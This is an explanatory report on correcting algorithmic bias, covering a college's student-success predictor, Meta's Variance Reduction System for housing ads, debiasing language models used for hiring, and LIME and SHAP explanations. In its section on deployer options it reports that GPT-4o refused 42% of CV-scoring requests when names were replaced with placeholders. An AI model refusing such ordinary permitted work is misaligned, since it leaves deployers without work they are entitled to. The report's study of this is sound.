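Group size was a poor guide to disadvantage, but the alternatives have problems too. McConvey and colleagues call international students the advantaged group because the system flagged them less often. Being flagged less often is an advantage for students who would complete anyway, but a disadvantage for those about to fail. Before any adjustment, the system missed a larger share of international non-completers than of domestic ones.

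The researchers ran both methods again, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now favoured domestic students. The gap in flagging rates narrowed from 16 percentage points to under 9, and the gap in the share of non-completers missed fell from 12.5 points to 3.7. Part of the fall in the second gap was levelling down, because the system now missed 49.9% of domestic non-completers instead of 43.8%. But it also missed fewer international non-completers, 46.2%, which was 10 points lower than before. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the researchers' version worked only when the group it was correcting was a minority.

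McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve dashboard figures while students face the same errors or worse ones. The method that nearly closed the gap between men and women fits the term well. The reversed reject option fits less easily, because it made the two groups' chances of being missed more equal and found more international students who needed help.

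The study covers one college and simulates the limits a vendor would impose. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their replica made the same predictions as the vendor's system, so the exact percentages may not apply even at that college. They also wrote their own versions of all six methods, with substantial changes to some, and did not test the method of Hardt and colleagues. They chose the group-size rule themselves, so another team's version of the reject option might not have produced the same mistake. The outcome measure is also crude because it counts a student who transfers to another college as unsuccessful, and nobody recorded which past students had received help.

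### When adjusting the outputs is enough

Separate thresholds change how many people in each group get a favourable decision, but not how people are ranked within a group. They are a reasonable response when the scores rank people well in every group and only the cut-off disadvantages one of them. They can't correct for a model that predicts the wrong thing. In the American health programme that predicted cost instead of illness, a lower threshold for Black patients would have admitted more of them, but it would still have selected those with the highest predicted costs rather than the sickest.

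Setting thresholds by group also requires enough people in each one. The Ontario test data included only 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown. The system wrongly flagged a third of those who would complete, but with so few students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 57%. Ferrara's warning about noise in small groups applies to the correction as well as the audit, because a threshold fitted to 42 people may reflect chance more than bias.

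A deployer that can meet these conditions should check how the change affects each group's errors, as with reweighting, and how many more people its staff would have to handle. The Ontario college could have done both with its own records, without the vendor's help.

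## Correcting outcomes in a running system: Meta's housing ads

The methods tested at the Ontario college set a rule in advance from old records, and the rule can go wrong when the people change. When a system makes many small decisions every hour, its operator can instead keep measuring how each group fares and adjust the system while it runs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built such a correction for housing ads after the US government sued it.

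### How an ad reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults living near Houston, but the budget may not stretch to all of them. Meta's software decides who sees the ad. Each time it can show an ad to a user, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person, and ranks them by this formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

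The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user. If the software predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad for a flat, the ad will win more auctions for women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach both.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by protected attributes (disparate treatment) and that its algorithms affected groups differently (disparate impact). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first case over algorithmic bias under that law.

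Meta settled the same day and denied wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a $115,054 penalty and stopped using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

### Measuring, adjusting and measuring again

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works, drawing on Meta's technical papers and court documents. Once an ad labelled as housing starts to run, Meta counts its impressions (the times it appears on somebody's screen) and calculates each group's share. It compares those shares with the make-up of the eligible audience, everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. If a group is getting too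 few impressions, the system raises the ad's bids for some users or lowers them for others. After another batch of impressions, Meta measures the shares again.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a normal bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the rival ads in each auction have a total value of 0.20 (the figures are invented). Women are getting too many of the ad's impressions.

| | Estimated action rate | Total value at normal bid | Bid multiplied by | Total value after adjustment |
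| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman in the audience | 2% | 0.25, wins | 0.7 | 0.19, loses |
| A man in the audience | 1% | 0.15, loses | 1.6 | 0.21, wins |

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode with BISG. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives neither for the individual user. It uses the latest group measurements and a numerical summary of the user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the shares closer to their targets. That summary must still contain some information related to sex and race, or the adjustments could not change the audience. The VRS therefore relies on proxies, which can also cause the kind of bias it is meant to correct.

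### What counts as an even audience

The settlement measures the gap with a quantity it calls variance, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. Each group is 10 points off, so the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The ½ avoids counting each of those impressions twice, once as a surplus for women and once as a shortfall for men.

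The eligible shares also count impressions, with each person weighted by the number of ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 200 ads and 100 women who each saw 300, the eligible split is 40% men and 60% women, and an ad delivered in that ratio has no variance. This makes some sense, because people who use Facebook more give Meta more chances to show them an ad. But it means the system aims to match each group's usual share of ad impressions rather than its share of people in the audience.

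A 10% limit also allows large differences. In the 40/60 example with equal eligible shares, men get two-thirds as many impressions as women. An employer whose selection rates differed that much would fail the four-fifths rule. Small groups have even less protection, because if a group makes up 8% of the eligible audience and never sees the ad, the variance by race can be as low as 8%, which is within the limit.

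Meta measures sex and race separately, so the formula can miss a skew that involves both. Suppose the eligible audience consists of equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, who all see the same number of ads. An ad shown equally to white men and Black women, and to no one else, would have zero variance on both measures. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children, none of which the VRS measures.

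### The targets and the reviewer

Meta has to keep only a target share of its housing ads within the limits. The Justice Department (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court, and they rose in three stages during 2023. The table compares the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions with the results from the first two periods in which those targets applied. The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

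| Share of ads with | Target | September–December 2023 | January–April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% |

These results come from Meta's own reports, which the consultancy Guidehouse checked every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the fees. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024) describes the check. Meta supplied the number of impressions each group received for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the share of ads within each limit. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta applied the formula correctly to the data it supplied.

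Guidehouse did not have the individual user records behind those totals, so it tested Meta's methods on invented data instead. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. Guidehouse accepted, partly on evidence from Meta, that the noise was unlikely to make compliance look better than it was.

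The review exposed two faults, neither big enough to change the verdict. Meta estimates the make-up of each eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users. While following up Guidehouse's tests, Meta discovered that its sampling software often returned too few people. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that about 10% of samples in the last weeks of 2023 were more than a quarter short. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because they carried a second label, such as employment.

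The settlement allowed Guidehouse to request any information it needed to verify the targets, and the court could settle disputes. But the targets do not cover what advertisers pay or how many different people see an ad, so Guidehouse had no clear basis for asking about either. Unlike Imana and colleagues, it also ran no ads of its own.

### Buying ads to test the system

Any advertiser can turn the VRS on by labelling an ad as housing. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with the label and one without, for 24 hours on budgets of $20 each. Because Meta requires the label on real housing ads, they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, some of which they expected Meta to deliver unevenly.

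Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, they uploaded audiences with only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others. They could then use Meta's report on where people saw the ad to count how many were Black and how many were white. With six ads, two attributes and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs.

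The VRS reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads, so there was less to correct.

The researchers didn't have the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS on. This is partly circular, since ads tend to be close to their own average, but a separate check supports the estimate. Meta matched more of the white voters than the Black voters to real accounts, which made the matched audiences about 43% Black, and the labelled ads averaged 42%. The drop in variance by race is also too consistent to be an accident of the method, and it shows that the system can do what the settlement required, at least for small campaigns in one state.

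Ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and cost 12% more per person reached. The VRS gives up some auctions the ad would have won and bids more to win others, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people. Meta passes this cost to advertisers without reporting it to them, because they don't see the individual bids or the adjustments.

Some of the correction was also levelling down. The unlabelled hair-product ad went mainly to Black users and women, so the VRS was bound to reduce their share. But in four of the six pairs for this ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. In a fifth, the number fell sharply in one group without a matching rise in the other.

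### Ads for jobs and credit

The lawsuit concerned only housing, but Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to employment and credit ads. Nobody had required this, and no agreed target covers those ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad under each label:

| Label | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
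| --- | --- |
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% for the credit and employment versions. The test was narrow, with one ad and three audiences, but the audiences were of the same kind and only the label differed. The most likely explanation is that Meta set a looser standard where it had no binding target. Imana and colleagues think Meta should publish the standard it applies. The extension has since come to matter for more ads, because in January 2025 Meta replaced the credit label with a broader one for financial products and services.

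### How the agreed measure shaped the result

Meta met the targets while its ads reached fewer people, and nothing in the settlement prevented that. The measure counts impressions, so showing an ad to the same person again counts as much as showing it to someone new. In Imana and colleagues' example, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance is zero. They recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

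The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

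There is no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the ads that met the limit with those that did not, because it received the number of impressions for every ad. Imana and colleagues recommend that reviewers make this comparison and that future agreements set separate targets for large and small campaigns.

A limit on variance alone also does not prevent levelling down. A simple addition would require that an ad reach at least as many people with the correction as without it. A minimum number of impressions would not be enough, because fewer people could see the ad more often. Meta would then have to absorb some of the cost of the correction, for example by charging advertisers less when the system raises a bid.

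### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. A more even audience therefore does not require the extra cost of the VRS, which results from Meta's design.

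Splitting a budget equally between groups does not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, so somebody would have to adjust the split as the ads ran. Dividing an audience by several attributes at once would produce many tiny campaigns. Most advertisers also do not know the race of their audience. Meta could divide the budget for them using its own estimates, but it would have to sort individual users into campaigns by estimated race, and the government had accused it of illegally classifying users by protected attributes. The VRS at least keeps race out of the decision about each person. Imana and colleagues offer budget-splitting as proof that better designs exist rather than as a finished replacement.

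Users could also have more say in what they see. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people switch off Meta's relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms ask users which of these ads they want. This would address one cause of the skew, because Meta would no longer have to guess people's interests from their past behaviour.

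### Where continuous correction can work

Advertising suits this kind of correction unusually well. Meta knows within seconds who has seen an ad, makes enough decisions in a day to measure each group's share of the views, and controls the bids. If too few men have seen an ad by noon, the system can show it to more of them in the afternoon. A lender waits months or years to find out who repays, so it could correct selection rates this way but not error rates. In welfare checks, investigating fewer women later would not help those already wrongly investigated.

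Even in advertising, Imana and colleagues saw the correction take effect only after a few hours, and the targets exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) also accepts whatever audience the advertiser chose, so if an advertiser targets a mostly white town, the VRS will aim for a mostly white audience.

### After court oversight

The settlement bound Meta for four years, until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no court filings between January 2023 and early November 2025, so neither side had asked to end the settlement early by then. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether Meta has kept using the VRS since oversight was due to end, and the settlement does not require it to do so after that date.

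The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations was due to expire with the settlement. But the Justice Department has since abandoned disparate impact, which was half of its case, so private plaintiffs are now more likely than the department to press Meta to keep the system. The results for credit and employment ads suggest that Meta might instead keep the system running but correct less.

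An outsider could check whether Meta still applies the correction in full by repeating the 18 race tests, which would cost $720 in ads. If ads labelled as housing are as skewed as unlabelled ones, Meta has probably switched the correction off. If the skew is somewhere in between, as it was for credit and employment ads, Meta has probably loosened it.

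## Reducing bias in language models

Meta could correct its housing ads because it could count who saw each one and adjust the bid. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to correct. They learn from vast collections of text to continue a prompt, the text a user gives them. Some employers now put a CV in the prompt and ask whether to interview the applicant.

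The earlier methods are hard to apply to language models. A model that summarises an application or drafts a reference does not produce a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Reweighting requires each person's group and outcome, but the web pages and books used for training don't come with those labels. One model is also used for thousands of purposes, and a limit on selection rates that suits hiring doesn't apply to translation. A CV rarely states the applicant's race, but the model may infer it from a name, a college or the dialect of a covering letter.

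### Changing one cue at a time

Researchers test language models for hiring bias with a method from labour economics. They make copies of a CV that differ only in the name and compare the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job ads and asked 14 models whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, in which one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

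Only pairs in which a model accepted one candidate and rejected the other affect the gap between White and Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 newer models, released between 2024 and April 2026, had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of these models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that vendors' training methods changed after 2023, but a single model from that year is weak evidence of a trend.

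A model that accepts Black-named and White-named candidates at equal rates may still be sensitive to names. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, accepted only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 904. These counts nearly cancel out, but the two candidates got different answers in 7% of pairs. Some of those differences may be random, which a tester could check by submitting the same CV twice.

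When a model has to choose between candidates, their order also affects its choice. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified people. When the prompt required a choice, all six tended to pick whoever came first. Reversing the order showed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly favoured the first position, though it had initially seemed to favour privileged candidates. In hiring, it leaned slightly towards the disadvantaged candidate.

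A name-swap test can't detect a neutral criterion that excludes more of one group. If a model marks applicants down for career breaks, it may score a man and a woman with the same break equally and still reject more women overall. An employer therefore also has to compare selection rates among its real applicants.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

It is easy to add an instruction to a prompt to ignore race and sex, and early studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked in more realistic conditions. They took more than 100 real CVs from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models to answer yes or no to interviewing each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs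 on fair hiring. One told models neither to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups nor to favour them.

The gaps were small with simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page to the prompts. The race gap in one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates, averaged over the four instructions. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured them by 6.6 to 8.9 points. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference.

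Asking the model for a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer reduced the race gaps to between 0.1 and 3.9 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gaps again, to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. Both tests used an older Claude model. Race and sex never appeared in the stated reasons.

Part of the effect may come from how strict the models were. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40% with the company details, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. Two other open models still accepted about 80% with the company details, and their race gaps were only 2.1 and 3.8 points. If a model accepts far more candidates in a test than the employer would, the test can miss a bias that affects borderline applicants.

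*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Japanese. The researchers had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 CVs on a ten-point scale under twelve pairs of male and female names. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the models were told to disregard name and sex, the gap was still 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. A gap this small matters mainly to candidates near a cut-off. The study tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

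### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and sex from inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point along one of them changes, for example, how strongly the model represents a person as male or female.

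To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short invented scenarios about Black and White people. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each dimension by its usual spread. Rescaling the result to a length of 1 gave the direction, u. They then measured where each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b. When the model reads a real CV, the edit moves every activation v to that midpoint:

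v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose there are only two dimensions, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 2 and 4 along u, so the midpoint b is 3. An activation of (5, 2.5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, which is 2 beyond the midpoint. Subtracting 2u gives (3.8, 0.9), which lies at the midpoint. Subtracting a multiple of u changes nothing at right angles to u, so most other information survives. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and sex, at every layer and every position in the text. In early trials they moved activations to zero along u instead of the midpoint, and some models stopped giving valid answers.

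The table shows gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive figures favour Black or female candidates.

| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, company details | Race, company details and editing | Sex, company details | Sex, company details and editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
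| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The editing clearly worked better than the instructions, but the averages make it look more effective than it was because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another.

The edit also closed the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates differently in different models. In Mistral Small, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 59% for Black candidates and 48% for White candidates. An employer using the method would therefore have to check each group's interview rate as well as the gap.

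Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by about 1 point or less in three of the models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. The edit also worked on a cue that had not been used to find the direction. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly White one. Before the edit, Mistral Small favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points, and afterwards it favoured the mostly White ones by 1.0. This is encouraging because an earlier attempt by other researchers had worked poorly on new prompts.

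Editing requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A vendor has them, and so does a deployer that runs an open model on its own computers, but a company that sends prompts to GPT or Claude does not. The 2026 hiring tests by Gao, Hoffstedde and their colleagues examined models only from the outside, so they did not test editing, though they support the findings on which groups the gaps favor and on the weakness of instructions. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and White) and gender (male and female), so age and disability would need directions and tests of their own.

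### Further training

Vendors can change a model more permanently by training it further on chosen examples. They already do this to every chatbot in a stage called post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A vendor could include examples in which CVs that differ only in the applicant's name get the same decision.

However, ordinary post-training can also introduce bias. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after this stage by asking them to choose between two applicants. Two had favoured White applicants by about 7 points, and post-training nearly eliminated those gaps. But it worsened the treatment of older applicants in eight of the ten models. On average, their chance of selection fell by 3.6 points relative to younger applicants.

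Post-training also made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs and more likely to agree with one another. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. It reached 20.1% for older applicants, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. If employers all use such models, an applicant whom one employer rejects will have less chance with the others, even when they buy from different vendors. A vendor that trains away one bias therefore needs to test for others, and an employer's own audit would not show how often the same people are rejected across the market.

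### Language models and tables of facts

For lending and similar decisions, where the inputs fit in a table, a deployer can avoid language models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used public data on income, reoffending and credit default to compare eight conventional debiasing methods, including adversarial debiasing and the reject option, with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini. The prompting methods turned each record into a sentence and gave the model 16 examples with known outcomes, sometimes chosen to balance the groups.

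On average, the conventional methods left a 48% smaller gap in selection rates and a 60% smaller gap in true positive rates than prompting did, and were 11% more accurate. Using GPT-5 and three other stronger models did not change the overall result on the income data. Prompting had looked better in earlier studies because they tested on equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. The average gap in selection rates between men and women was 7 percentage points on such a test set, but 16 with the natural mix of people.

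Li and colleagues then trained two language models on all the records instead of showing them 16. This worked better, but the data still needed correction. GPT-4o-mini trained on the original reoffending records had a 43-point gap in selection rates between races. Relabelling group membership with Xiao and colleagues' method reduced the gap to 12 points. Even with such corrections, the trained language models were not significantly fairer than conventional models in any of 18 comparisons. A lender that already has its data in a table therefore has no fairness reason to replace its model with a language model.

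### Associations that explicit tests miss

Many bias tests use questions that invite a stereotype and measure how often the model avoids it. Current models do well on these tests. All six models that Bhargava and colleagues tested scored between 91% and 95% on one widely used set of questions.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues found no bias in GPT-4 on three benchmarks for explicit bias, but did find it with an indirect test adapted from psychology. The model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and has to pair each word with a name (*Could you be wrong*, 2025). Most of the models that passed explicit tests still matched words to names in stereotyped ways. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test results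 also help predict a model's decisions, and that debiasing aimed at explicit stereotypes may leave these associations in place. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), Lin and Li note that research on reducing these associations is still limited.

Associations are a warning sign, but they don't show which group a system will harm. A model might link women's names to the kitchen and still favour women's CVs, as most of the newer models in the hiring tests did. The name-swap test is more informative for an employer because it measures the decision itself.

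### When equal answers are wrong

Making a model ignore group differences can also produce errors. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft. The draft applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer is wrong about the law. In medicine, advice on a drug that can harm a foetus should depend on whether the patient could be pregnant. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with 16,000 questions and found that existing debiasing methods may make such errors worse.

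Newer models differ widely in how often they give unequal answers about candidates of different races. Bhargava and colleagues asked models both who was likely to be selected and who should be. When two candidates differed by race, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal outcomes in 82% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in only 2%. GPT-5.5's predictions would be of little use to someone studying discrimination, though declining to guess may sometimes be reasonable caution. When asked who should be selected, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unequal answers in 32% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 17%. GPT-5.5's rate was probably higher for this question because some of the prompts told it to pick one candidate. Its tendency towards equal answers may still help an employer.

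The models may contain information about the relevant differences but default to equal treatment as an easy rule. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that ten models did better when they first identified which group differences mattered and then made the decision in a separate step. Internal editing is risky here because it removes information about sex whether or not the question depends on it. A vendor should use it for screening CVs but turn it off for medical advice.

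### What a deployer can do through an interface

A deployer that can only send prompts can still remove names from the input, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore them. In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions of each CV were then identical. Real CVs contain other cues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found bias in anonymised CVs that differed only in subtle cultural markers. Treatment was more unequal when models scored candidates for a shortlist than when they compared two directly, because a small change in score can decide who makes the list. Removing names can also lead to refusals. GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

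A deployer can also give the language model a narrower task, such as extracting qualifications and years of experience into a table, and use a conventional model, which the deployer can debias, to make the decision. The deployer should also test the extraction for bias. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines CV summaries using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, so that the result does not depend on a few unusual names.

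The test should use the deployer's real prompt, job descriptions and rejection rate, since Karvonen and Marks found that each added detail could change the result. If the model compares candidates, the test should present each pair in both orders. If 7% of pairs get different decisions, as with GPT-5.4-mini, a deployer needs about 1,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be 2.6 points, which is larger than the gap. Copies of CVs are easy to make, so the deployer can repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

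If a gap remains, the employer can switch to another model that passes the same test, ask the vendor to fix the current one, or stop using language models to choose whom to interview. Title VII bars an American employer from subtracting the average gap from women's scores.

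## Explaining a decision by scoring its inputs

An employer whose model favours one group may want to know which parts of a CV are responsible, and the applicants it rejects may want to know why. Debiasing methods can change such decisions but do not explain them. Feature attribution tries to explain a decision by giving each input a number for its share in the result, such as +30 for income and +20 for postcode. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, only require running the model many times on altered inputs, so a deployer can often use them on a system it bought.

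### LIME: a simple formula around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments. LIME generates a few thousand invented applicants with slightly different incomes and payment records, and runs the bank's model on each. It then finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the model's scores, counting the invented applicants most like the real one more heavily. The result might be:

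score ≈ 25 + 1.2 × income in £1,000s − 8 × missed payments

For this applicant the formula gives 45. Near this case, an extra £1,000 of income adds 1.2 points and each missed payment removes 8.

The analyst has to choose how wide a neighbourhood the formula should cover. A straight-line formula fitted to a wide neighbourhood can miss a sudden drop in the score, while one fitted to a narrow neighbourhood may not hold for a change as large as the applicant is considering.

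Because the invented applicants are random, two runs on the same case also give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared this variation with the effect of rounding an input into bands. With five or more bands, rounding changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME did. SHAP's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times less between runs than LIME's.

### SHAP: sharing out the score

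SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in 2017, treats a model's inputs as players on a team and scores them with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a bank's model uses income and postcode to score applicants, and gives one applicant 90. If neither input is known, the expected score is 40, the average for all applicants. It is 60 with only income known and 50 with only postcode. Income adds 20 points if it comes first (from 40 to 60) and 40 points if it comes after postcode (from 50 to 90). SHAP averages these two amounts, so income gets 30 points. Postcode adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. The two shares add up to 50, the difference between the applicant's score of 90 and the average of 40.

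For any number of inputs, the share of input j is:

φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, this share is always one half. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample or, for models built from decision trees, uses a faster exact method.

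SHAP's shares hide how inputs work together. Suppose income adds 20 points on its own and postcode adds 10, but together they add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally, giving income 30 and postcode 20. Someone who sees only those shares cannot tell that each input would add less without the other.

### How the baseline changes the answer

SHAP usually calculates a score with the postcode unknown by filling in other people's postcodes and averaging the results. The analyst chooses these other people, who are called the baseline. The table compares the same applicant with all applicants and then with approved applicants only.

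| | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: approved applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with neither input known | 40 | 80 |
| Score with income only | 60 | 82 |
| Score with postcode only | 50 | 86 |
| Score with both | 90 | 90 |
| Income's share | 30 | 3 |
| Postcode's share | 20 | 7 |

The applicant, the model and the score are the same in both columns. Income ranks first when the applicant is compared with everyone, but postcode ranks first in the comparison with approved applicants, because most of them have similar incomes. Neither ranking is wrong, and which one is more useful depends on the reader. Someone who has just missed out on a loan would probably want the comparison with approved applicants, while a developer looking for odd behaviour might prefer the comparison with everyone. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method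 is free of assumptions like this choice of comparison group, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Heatmaps for images

For pictures, developers often use gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Software can calculate them for every pixel at once, but it needs access to the model's inner workings. The Integrated Gradients method starts from a baseline picture, often entirely black, turns it step by step into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM highlights broader regions. Both produce a heatmap that users can lay over the picture.

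Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites a chest X-ray benchmark on which seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists.

### What input scores are good for

Input scores can help a developer who can investigate unexpected results. If age scores far higher than the other inputs for one applicant, the developer may check the record and find an age of 999. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because the picture contains snow. A heatmap might reveal this error by highlighting the background.

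Scores can also expose a leaked label, an input that contains the answer. Suppose a model predicts loan defaults almost perfectly, and the scoring method attributes its predictions mostly to the number of calls from the debt collection department. The bank makes those calls only after a customer stops paying, so the model will fail on new applicants.

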